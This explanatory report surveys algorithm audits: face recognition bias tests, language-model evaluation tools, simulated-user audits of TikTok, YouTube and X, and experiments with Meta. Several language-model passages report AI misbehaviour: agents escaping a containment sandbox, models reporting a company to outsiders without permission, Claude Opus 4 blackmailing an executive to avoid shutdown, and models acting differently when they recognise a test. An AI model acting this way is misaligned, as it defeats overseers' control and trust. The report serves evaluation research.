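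NIST tests software on far more people than Gender Shades could. In a 2019 report on face recognition software, NIST found that the rate of false positives, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. False negative rates varied much less. NIST now keeps an updated summary of each algorithm's results by age, sex and race on its *FRTE Demographics* page.

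For age estimation, NIST reran its 2014 study on the same 6.2 million visa photographs, and most of the new algorithms beat the best of the old ones. But among people aged 14 to 30, the average error ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. The study used country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026, both average errors and demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest algorithms.

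A NIST score applies to the version tested, and customers may be running an older one. Grother's slides on NIST's face recognition tests list the use of "legacy" algorithms as a risk. One example is the face recognition software that all UK police forces can use to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the government commissioned an independent test of this software in winter 2023 from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

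The laboratory counted how often a search returned a match for someone who was not in the database. At a low setting, two faces need less similarity to count as a possible match, so a search produces more leads, including more innocent people. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, one low setting produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

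The police chose the setting. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known about the bias for over a year, and that forces successfully argued against a measure to reduce it because the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found out only in late November 2025, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called "disappointing". The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, it described the algorithm as having "no statistically significant" bias, which is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect bias.

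### Shared tools for language models

TuringBox faced a shortage of systems to test, which developers of language models have largely removed. Most sell access through an API and some publish their models' weights, so anyone can send the same prompts to the same model. Testers mainly needed common software, and the UK's AI Security Institute released its framework, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. An Inspect test consists of a dataset of inputs (usually with the answers or results to look for), a "solver" that determines how the model works on each input, and a scorer. The solver may ask for a single reply or let the model act as an agent, using tools over many steps.

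The parts of an Inspect test closely resemble the stimulus, system and metric of a TuringBox box. Because the test is separate from the model, a researcher can run it on another model by changing one setting. Inspect logs each message and tool call, so others can check how a score was produced. It can also confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, although in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them during a test. A public collection has more than a hundred ready-made tests for Inspect.

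A fixed dataset covers only the situations somebody thought to write down. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, uses one language model to test another in a mostly improvised conversation. A researcher might use it to find out whether a model working inside a company would report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

1. The researcher writes a short scenario in ordinary language. For example, the target model is an office assistant that comes across records of illegal dumping.
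2. An "auditor" model turns this into a simulated workplace. It writes the target's instructions, plays the manager and invents tools, such as one for reading files and one for sending email.
3. The target asks to open a file, and the auditor makes up the contents. No real file or email account exists.
4. The auditor decides what to do next from the target's reaction. It may add pressure, or go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
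5. A third model, the judge, reads the full transcript and scores it on a list of behaviours such as deception and flattery, citing passages as evidence.
6. The researcher compares average scores across models and reads the worst transcripts.

In its first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea. They seemed to be reacting more to a familiar storyline than to any harm, which a tester would miss by using only scenarios about real crimes. Such trials are good for discovering behaviours but much worse for estimating how common they are in everyday use, because the scenarios are deliberately extreme and the auditor keeps pressuring the model.

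Leaderboards give everyone the same comparison without each team having to run it. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, found that developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the situations in the study's core set, and that some prominent models had no test in common. They ran 30 models themselves and raised the average to 96%. Chatbot Arena instead ranks models by visitors' preferences. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they think is better.

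Open-weight models come closest to the fixed copy that TuringBox needed, because nobody else can alter a file once researchers have downloaded it. But the largest models need more computing power than most university groups own. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US facility led by Northeastern University, keeps such models loaded on shared machines. Researchers write experiments on their own computers and send them there to run. They can read and change the model's internal values, which no ordinary commercial API allows.

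### Copies, versions and judges

The version that testers reach may not be the one that the public gets. In April 2025 Meta entered Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where it came second. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and when the Arena tested the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd. Less deliberate differences are common. A consumer chatbot usually adds hidden instructions, web search, memory and safety filters to its model, so it may behave differently from the same model tested through the API.

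A company can also change a model without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 in March and again in June 2023 whether given numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. GPT-4 did worse partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. An audit of the March version would have been out of date within three months, and readers could not have known this if the audit identified the model only as "GPT-4".

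The remedy is again to repeat the test, ideally on a schedule. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge Finalists* includes a program by Neal Lathia of Monzo Bank that tests Google's sentiment API weekly on an open dataset and publishes the results as a timeline. Such a program can show that something has changed, but not what the company did. Many developers also offer dated versions that stay the same for a while, but eventually retire them.

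Automated judges make mistakes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. It gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer judges seem to do better, at least on some tasks. In December 2025, Anthropic compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts for Bloom, a tool that generates many scenarios for a single behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the transcripts most like people did, with a correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. But the sample was small, and a judge can rank transcripts correctly while scoring all of them too leniently. Testers who want to report how often a model misbehaves therefore still need people to check what the judge counts as misbehaviour.

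### Models that recognise a test

Language models, unlike face classifiers, can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking how likely each was to be a test. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would assign the test a higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the model was acting as an agent, which is also where testers most want to observe dangerous behaviour.

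Recognising a test matters because models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. They asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

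The gap is large, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. A model already likely to blackmail might reason differently about its situation, or write down a belief that fits what it is about to do. If the belief did cause most of the difference, a test that the model recognises as one could badly understate its harmful behaviour in use. A test could also overstate that behaviour, since a model that takes the scenario for a game may act harmfully because the story seems to call for a villain.

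Testers have responded by making their scenarios more realistic. A second version of Petri, which Anthropic released in January 2026, added a filter to catch implausible moves by the auditor before they reach the target. A filter can remove only the clues its makers know about, and a target may still recognise a test even if its reasoning no longer mentions it.

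## Tests with simulated users on live platforms

An auditor can test a language model by sending prompts to its API, but testing a social media feed from outside requires a viewer, because the feed depends on who is looking at it. In a sock puppet audit, the viewer is a simulated user whose age, location and viewing history the auditor chooses.

### Running a simulated-user audit

The auditor starts with profiles that differ in only one trait, such as the date of birth given at registration. Location needs care because platforms infer it from a device's network address and, on phones, from GPS. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) rented 100 residential network addresses, matched each account's language and time zone to the United States, and checked that nothing revealed its computers' real location. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube,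 avoided having to fake a location by running its browsers on machines in Kyrgyzstan.

A new account has no history, so the auditor creates one. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a design in which each fresh browser profile plays a sports video on YouTube, visits 20 news articles on other websites, and then returns to YouTube's homepage. Six groups of profiles visit different kinds of article, some political and some containing misinformation. If the groups then get different recommendations, YouTube is probably using what people read on other websites.

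A script then controls the account's browsing. The bots in *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) let YouTube's French news videos play one after another without clicking, liking or searching. Other scripts watch or skip videos according to a rule. Software records everything the platform displays, including what the account skips. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used the open-source tool SOAP on TikTok and Instagram. SOAP saves the platform's full response to the browser and has a language model categorise the content.

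People should check a sample of the labels before the auditor compares the groups. In the comparison, the auditor should count each account as one observation, even if it sees a thousand videos, because those videos all depend on the same history.

### Identical accounts as controls

Two accounts with the same traits and history still see different content. The platform may have put them in different experiments, or its ranking may include some randomness. An auditor who compares one 16-year-old's account with one 21-year-old's therefore cannot tell how much of the difference is due to age. To solve this, the auditor can run some pairs of identical accounts alongside the pairs that differ in age.

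In an invented example, identical pairs of accounts differ in 30% of their results, and pairs given different ages differ in 38%. The auditor attributes only the extra 8 percentage points to age, because accounts of the same age also differ. Without the identical pairs as controls, the auditor might have attributed the whole 38% to age.

The 8 points have a margin of error too. Suppose there are 20 pairs of each kind, and the share of differing results varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is then

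√(10² / 20 + 10² / 20) ≈ 3.2 points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points. With only five pairs of each kind, the interval would include zero however many videos each account watched.

### Early audits of adverts and prices

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) used about the simplest simulated user possible, a browser with no browsing history. A Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" had produced an advert hinting at an arrest, although the advertiser, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, had no arrest record under that name. Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names, according to earlier research, were given mostly to black babies or mostly to white babies. In September and October 2012, she searched for each name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied adverts, clearing the browser's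 cookies before each search.

In searches on Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of Instant Checkmate's adverts beside black-identifying names and 48% of those beside white-identifying names. On Google.com, 92% of the company's adverts beside black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% of those beside white-identifying names. Gaps this large would rarely occur by chance, but the searches could not show who caused them. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same advert texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Google's system may have learned from users' clicks which text worked best beside which name.

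Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, combined real and simulated users. They recruited about 300 people to search 16 shopping and travel sites. Each time someone searched, the researchers' software sent the same search from two clean browsers. Differences between the clean browsers' results measured the noise, and any further difference in the real user's results counted as personalisation. The researchers found some personalisation on nine of the 16.

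Real users differ in too many ways to isolate what a site is reacting to, so the group then created accounts and varied one feature at a time, such as the browser or the purchase history. On Cheaptickets and Orbitz, some hotel rooms were about $12 a night cheaper for logged-in members. Expedia and Hotels.com seemed to assign visitors to groups at random and steer some of them towards more expensive hotels. As in the Instacart case, prices or rankings can vary between customers for reasons unrelated to who they are.

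### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, forbids platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues tested whether TikTok complies in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). They created four pairs of accounts, each with one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21. The users in each pair had the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). All eight accounts used a desktop browser and appeared to be in Germany. TikTok could learn the users' ages only from the dates of birth given at registration.

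On the first day, each account searched for terms such as "makeup". GPT-4.1 classified each video, based on its description, as matching the account's interest or not. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Then, for ten days in December 2025, every account browsed TikTok's "For You" feed for an hour a day, engaging with videos on its interest and skipping the rest. The two accounts in a pair always ran at the same time.

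A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, sorted the videos into four types based on three frames from each. Formal adverts are videos that advertisers pay TikTok to show. Disclosed adverts are promotional videos that creators have labelled as such, and undisclosed adverts are promotional videos without a label. Everything else counted as non-advertising. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos and agreed with the model's classification in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases.

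They dropped the two politics accounts because their feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics, which the model labelled poorly. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising.

Solarova and colleagues measured profiling by comparing accounts of the same age with different interests. Beauty was the subject of 92% of the 148 creator adverts (disclosed and undisclosed) shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty, compared with 6% of the 89 shown to the other two minors. The profiling effect is the difference, 86 percentage points.

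| Account | Formal adverts | Profiling effect (points) | Creator adverts | Profiling effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 21 | −24 | 148 | +86 |
| Beauty, age 21 | 6 | +16 | 240 | +60 |
| Fitness, age 17 | 0 | not measurable | 45 | +84 |
| Fitness, age 20 | 301 | +10 | 233 | +67 |
| Gaming, age 16 | 7 | +33 | 44 | +93 |
| Gaming, age 21 | 208 | +14 | 93 | +87 |

*Adverts shown to six simulated users over ten days, from Solarova and colleagues.*

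The three minors saw 28 formal adverts and the three adults saw 515. The researchers found no consistent profiling in the minors' formal adverts and concluded that TikTok was complying with the ban, but 28 adverts are too few to rule profiling out. Three of the gaming minor's seven adverts were for gaming, compared with two of the other minors' 21. This difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test. Under an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

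The audit also had no identical control accounts. In the beauty pair, the minor saw more formal adverts than the adult, but with only one account of each age, it is impossible to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

The profiling effects for creator adverts are too large to come from labelling errors or ordinary variation between accounts. Of the 237 creator adverts shown to the minors' accounts, 223 had no label. Solarova and colleagues emphasise that the minors' effects were five to eight times those for the adults' formal adverts, but this compares two different systems. The adults' creator adverts also showed effects of 60 to 87 points. Influencers' paid videos reach users through the same feed as other videos, and an account that likes only beauty videos will mostly get beauty videos, including paid ones. The audit is therefore good evidence that TikTok shows personalised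 commercial content to accounts registered to minors, but not that it targets minors in particular.

The researchers' legal argument doesn't depend on targeting. Article 3(r) of the DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. The ban on profiling minors therefore applies if a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to promote a lipstick video, but not if the brand pays an influencer to post the same video, because TikTok receives nothing for promoting it. TikTok gives creators a way to declare commercial content, as the DSA requires, but the DSA places no direct duty on platforms to find undeclared commercial videos. Other EU law prohibits hidden marketing, though the researchers note that it does not specifically require platforms to stop delivering such marketing to minors through personalisation.

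Solarova and colleagues propose that EU law define advertising by its commercial purpose, regardless of who receives the money, and extend the ban on profiling minors to everything that definition covers. They also want platforms to be responsible for correcting missing labels, and want the DSA's annual audits to include tests like theirs.

### Political videos on TikTok

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit with several accounts for each condition. Every week for 27 weeks, the researchers created 21 accounts on 21 phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever the "For You" feed served. Three accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped the partisan videos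 to provide a neutral baseline.

The accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. The researchers could classify only the 26% with English transcripts, using a majority vote of three language models. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side, most of which attacked Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

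To test whether popularity explained the skew towards Republican videos, the researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had considered only public measures such as likes, comments and follower numbers. The observed skew was substantially larger than these models predicted.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that TikTok treated the accounts differently because of the kind of creator they watched. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels used to train the accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. The audit therefore shows that TikTok treated the two sets of accounts unequally, but not that it favoured a party.

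### Separating the algorithm from the user

A feed full of partisan videos may reflect the algorithm, the user's choices or both. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated these influences with bots that copied real people. They used data from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded, and chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Most were heavy in far-right content, although such histories made up only about 1% of the original sample.

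For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one from the homepage at random. The researchers ran the experiment up to three times for each history because even identical accounts get different recommendations.

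The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and larger for people who watched more far-right content. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

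The researchers concluded that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that heavy viewers of far-right videos would have seen fewer of them if they had switched to letting YouTube choose every video. The real viewing histories include videos that people found through recommendations, so part of what the study counts as preference may be the effect of earlier recommendations. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply only to the recommendation system after YouTube changed it in 2019.

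*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) audited Twitter's friend suggestions and found that simulated users who ignored them built more homogeneous networks than those who followed them.

### Language models as simulated users

Scripted accounts behave predictably, and their behaviour usually changes along with the trait under study. A "conservative" bot, for example, is one that watches conservative videos. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to separate what a user does from what the platform can see about them. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types. One was a young black woman in Tennessee with a degree and left-wing views. GPT-4o read the persona and each post on X (formerly Twitter), then chose whether to like the post, follow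 its author, read the replies or ignore it.

Every copy of a persona had the same instructions, but some copies gave X a different age, location or gender. In the gender test, for example, the copies of the Tennessee persona had men's names, but GPT-4o still acted as the woman. The unchanged copies served as controls. The team planned 1,120 accounts, 20 for each version of each persona, but only 826 passed X's verification. These accounts ran for up to 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024.

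Each account read both the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the algorithmic one, an increase of 39%. The share of right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% to about 18.4%, with increases for both left-wing and right-wing personas. The share of left-leaning posts did not change detectably overall. These results are compatible with the YouTube study, because an algorithm can show more partisan content than a chronological feed and still show less than committed partisans choose for themselves.

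Age, gender and location made little difference on average. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. X may treat the same signal differently for different kinds of user, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

There is little evidence that such agents browse as people do. Morosini and colleagues did not compare their agents with real users, and the activity logs give reason to doubt that the two behave alike. The agents opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, but followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. They made each decision with no memory of the previous post. Their instructions were to react to at least 20% of posts, and they reacted to about 63%.

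The researchers reply that the agents only need to behave consistently, and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. A constant bias would cancel out when they compare copies of one persona, unless X responds to age differently in accounts that open so many replies. They accept that the agents' habits may have affected how much the algorithmic feed amplified each kind of post.

Other realism checks have been narrower. Solarova's group found that its model correctly judged whether a video matched a topic 95% to 98% of the time. The software can therefore recognise a makeup video, but the check doesn't show whether a 16-year-old would watch it. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* tested its browser settings against bot detectors, which check whether an account looks human to software. In laboratory experiments, language models often react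 more strongly than people do. If they also do so on social media, their feeds could become more extreme than those of the people they imitate. Researchers are starting to treat the realism of simulated users as a problem in its own right, and Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) devoted a conference tutorial to it, *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*.

### Detection, cost and shelf life

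Platforms try to remove fake accounts, which usually breach their terms of service and can expose researchers to legal risk. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, Ibrahim's team describes how it tried to avoid detection. The researchers gave each phone a false GPS position and connected it through their own servers, because TikTok might have recognised the addresses of commercial ones. They also factory-reset every phone weekly. Even so, only 323 of 567 attempted runs were usable, and TikTok's stronger bot detection ended data collection after 11 November 2024.

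The risk of detection also weakened the design. The team used no neutral accounts in New York or Texas because running more phones at once would have made them easier to spot. A platform could also show suspected bots a different feed without blocking them, and the auditor might never notice.

Many audits are small because of their cost. Solarova and colleagues needed expensive hardware and had to watch their accounts continuously, which limited them to one country, ten days and a single interest per account. They used new accounts, as did the other TikTok audit and the one on X, so the results of all three audits may not hold for someone who has used a platform for years.

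Findings are often old by the time they appear. Ibrahim and colleagues published 18 months after the election they studied. The audit of French news on YouTube covers January to April 2022 and came out in November 2026. By the time the X audit appeared in July 2026, X had published code for its recommendation system, but without the model weights and data that outsiders would need to check what the feed does. Repeating audits on a schedule would help with this too, but the accounts would have to last longer.

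### What only simulated users can test

Without a platform's cooperation, simulated users are the only way to change one fact about a user, such as their date of birth, while holding everything else constant. They can also stand in for people who rarely volunteer for research, such as heavy viewers of far-right videos, and for children, whom researchers should not deliberately expose to harmful content.

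If the law forbade all personalised commercial content for minors, researchers could show a breach with a few well-documented test accounts and controls to rule out coincidence. To estimate how many real teenagers see such content, they would need records from the teenagers themselves.

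## Records from real users and experiments on their feeds

Researchers need volunteers to find out how many real people get a certain treatment from a platform and whether it changes what they think. Some volunteers install software or donate their data so that researchers can see what the platform showed them. Others let researchers change their feeds at random and measure the effect.

### Recording what volunteers see

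Most panels use a browser extension, a small program that copies posts, adverts or search results from the pages the browser displays and sends them to the researchers. Volunteers can instead ask a company for a copy of their personal data, as EU law entitles them to, and donate the file. The file can cover years of past use, including use on a phone, which a browser extension cannot record. But it mostly lists what the person did, such as watching a video, and may leave out posts they scrolled past. It may also contain private messages, so some research teams ask volunteers to run a program on their own computers that extracts only what the study needs.

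The Markup, an American newsroom, ran one of the best-known early panels. In late 2020 it began paying more than a thousand people to use Citizen Browser, a desktop program that automatically recorded their Facebook feeds. In January 2021 it reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to panel members, although Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that the company had stopped. Facebook blamed technical problems. This finding didn't require a nationally representative panel, since a few clear cases were enough to show that the recommendations had continued.

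Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, using a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Its 2021 report found that YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. This figure is hard to interpret because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations produced more than 70% of all viewing time. More usefully, the report found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people who install an extension called RegretsReporter probably already have complaints about YouTube.

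In 2022 Mozilla used the extension for an experiment with more than 20,000 people. The extension gave them a button for rejecting a video and decided at random what the button did. For some people the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, and for a control group it sent nothing. The "Don't recommend channel" signal prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

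University researchers have mostly used their panels to study politics. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) used a browser extension that collected a year of earlier browsing history and removed itself when the study ended. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) covers more than 1,100 American users from 2012 to 2023 and found that people over 55 had significantly more exposure to political content than people aged 18 to 24. It measured what people could have seen, which may differ from what Facebook showed them.

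### The National Internet Observatory

The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston provides software and volunteers for many researchers at once. It has a $15.7 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, according to Stening's *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*. Data collection began in November 2022. The observatory's *For Researchers* page reports about 10,000 participants, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 are now active.

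People join the National Internet Observatory by installing a browser extension or a phone app. It pays them $10 for using one of these for at least 30 days, or $15 for using more than one. Before joining, they must pass a seven-question quiz on what they are agreeing to, which Quintana Mathé describes in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*. One question checks that they know the Observatory cannot guarantee their anonymity. Anyone who gets fewer than five right has to take the quiz again.

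The extension records which pages people visit and whether they are actively using the browser. It also saves copies of what selected sites displayed, including Google, YouTube, Amazon and ChatGPT. The phone apps record which other apps people open and for how long, along with some of the content. According to the National Internet Observatory's *FAQ*, the extension ignores private browsing windows, and a number replaces each participant's name. A participant's name still enters the data if they search for it.

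Outside researchers therefore have to analyse the data on the Observatory's own computers. Staff inspect every graph and table before it leaves, and each result must cover at least 30 people. Participants can withdraw at any time, but the Observatory indefinitely keeps the data it already has.

The National Internet Observatory first gave outside researchers access to its data in 2025, with 13 approved projects (Network Science Institute, *The National Internet Observatory welcomes its first external researchers*, 2025). Researchers can now apply for data that include searches, time spent on web pages, and conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini (National Internet Observatory, *Beyond APIs*, 2026).

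In an early test, the Observatory's team repeated a study of Google Search during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. That study had found more partisan and unreliable news among the links people followed than among the results Google showed them. The team got the same result in a few weeks instead of several years, with about three times as many users. It then compared platforms and found that liberals and conservatives generally saw similar information on Google and Reddit, but very different information on Facebook and X. Some of that difference must come from whom people choose to follow, which matters much more on Facebook and X than on a search engine.

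The panel does not closely resemble the US population. According to Quintana Mathé, only 17% of active participants had no education beyond high school, compared with 38% of Americans, and only 7% were 65 or older, compared with 22%. Liberals were overrepresented, and many participants were professional survey takers. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but this doesn't help if the few older people willing to install tracking software use the internet differently from those who refuse.

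Recruitment costs about $50 per participant, and roughly 21% leave each month. At that rate, just under half of a new group would remain after three months and about 6% after a year, so the Observatory has to keep recruiting.

### Experiments run with Meta

A panel can show that people with extreme views see extreme posts, but not whether the posts produced the views. An experiment can test this because researchers assign feeds at random.

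The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, began the project with the academics Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The lead academics took no payment, had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the text of the papers. Meta could not block publication.

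In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) started with data on every active adult user in the United States, which only Meta could supply. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts and news each made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

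The researchers recruited 23,377 people through invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. These posts made up 36.2% of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Because Facebook made the change itself, the change could also apply on people's phones. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes they had listed in advance, including affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

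In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. In another experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from users' feeds. Neither change noticeably affected political attitudes.

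Clegg (2023), in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, wrote for Meta that the results added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they lasted three months, during an unusually tense election, and most participants had presumably used the platforms for years beforehand. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but a smaller effect might still matter on a platform with 231 million American users. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, objects that nobody can know how far the results generalise without repeating the experiments elsewhere, and considers this impossible.

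### The algorithm that changed during the study

Meta altered Facebook's ranking while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

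The omission affects one of their main findings, that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. In a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain much of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

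Suppose the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content and the algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of what the algorithm would otherwise have shown, the algorithmic feed would have had 59 / 0.76, or about 78 units, without them. The algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measured drop began more than a month into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have distorted their estimate.

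The two groups are still comparable, because people were assigned to them at random and both lived through the same election. But the experiment compares a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily changed, so it is weak evidence about Facebook's usual algorithm, which could polarise people without this experiment detecting it. This criticism applies less to Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both of its groups had the altered algorithm and differed only in how it ranked like-minded sources.

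Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Science published the criticism together with a response from the original authors, Courthouse News reports. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers had not discussed it widely. Bagchi and colleagues also made the more general point that a company that knows it is under study could temporarily improve its feed, because platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans before an experiment.

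The 2020 feed no longer exists. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how later changes made news less visible.

### Re-ranking X without its help

Researchers can avoid depending on the company by changing the feed inside each volunteer's browser. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains this method for other teams. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used it on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. *Science* published the study in 2025.

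When a participant opened X, an extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server. There, a language model scored each political post from 0 to 8, with one point for each hostile or antidemocratic attitude it expressed, such as support for partisan violence. In one experiment, the extension moved posts that scored 4 or more far down the feed, and in the other it added more of these posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unchanged. The process delayed everyone's feed by about three seconds, so the delay could not explain a difference between groups.

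The 1,256 people who completed the study saw their usual feed for three days before the seven-day experiment. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both 95% intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 colder). But chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments had separate control groups and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicted.

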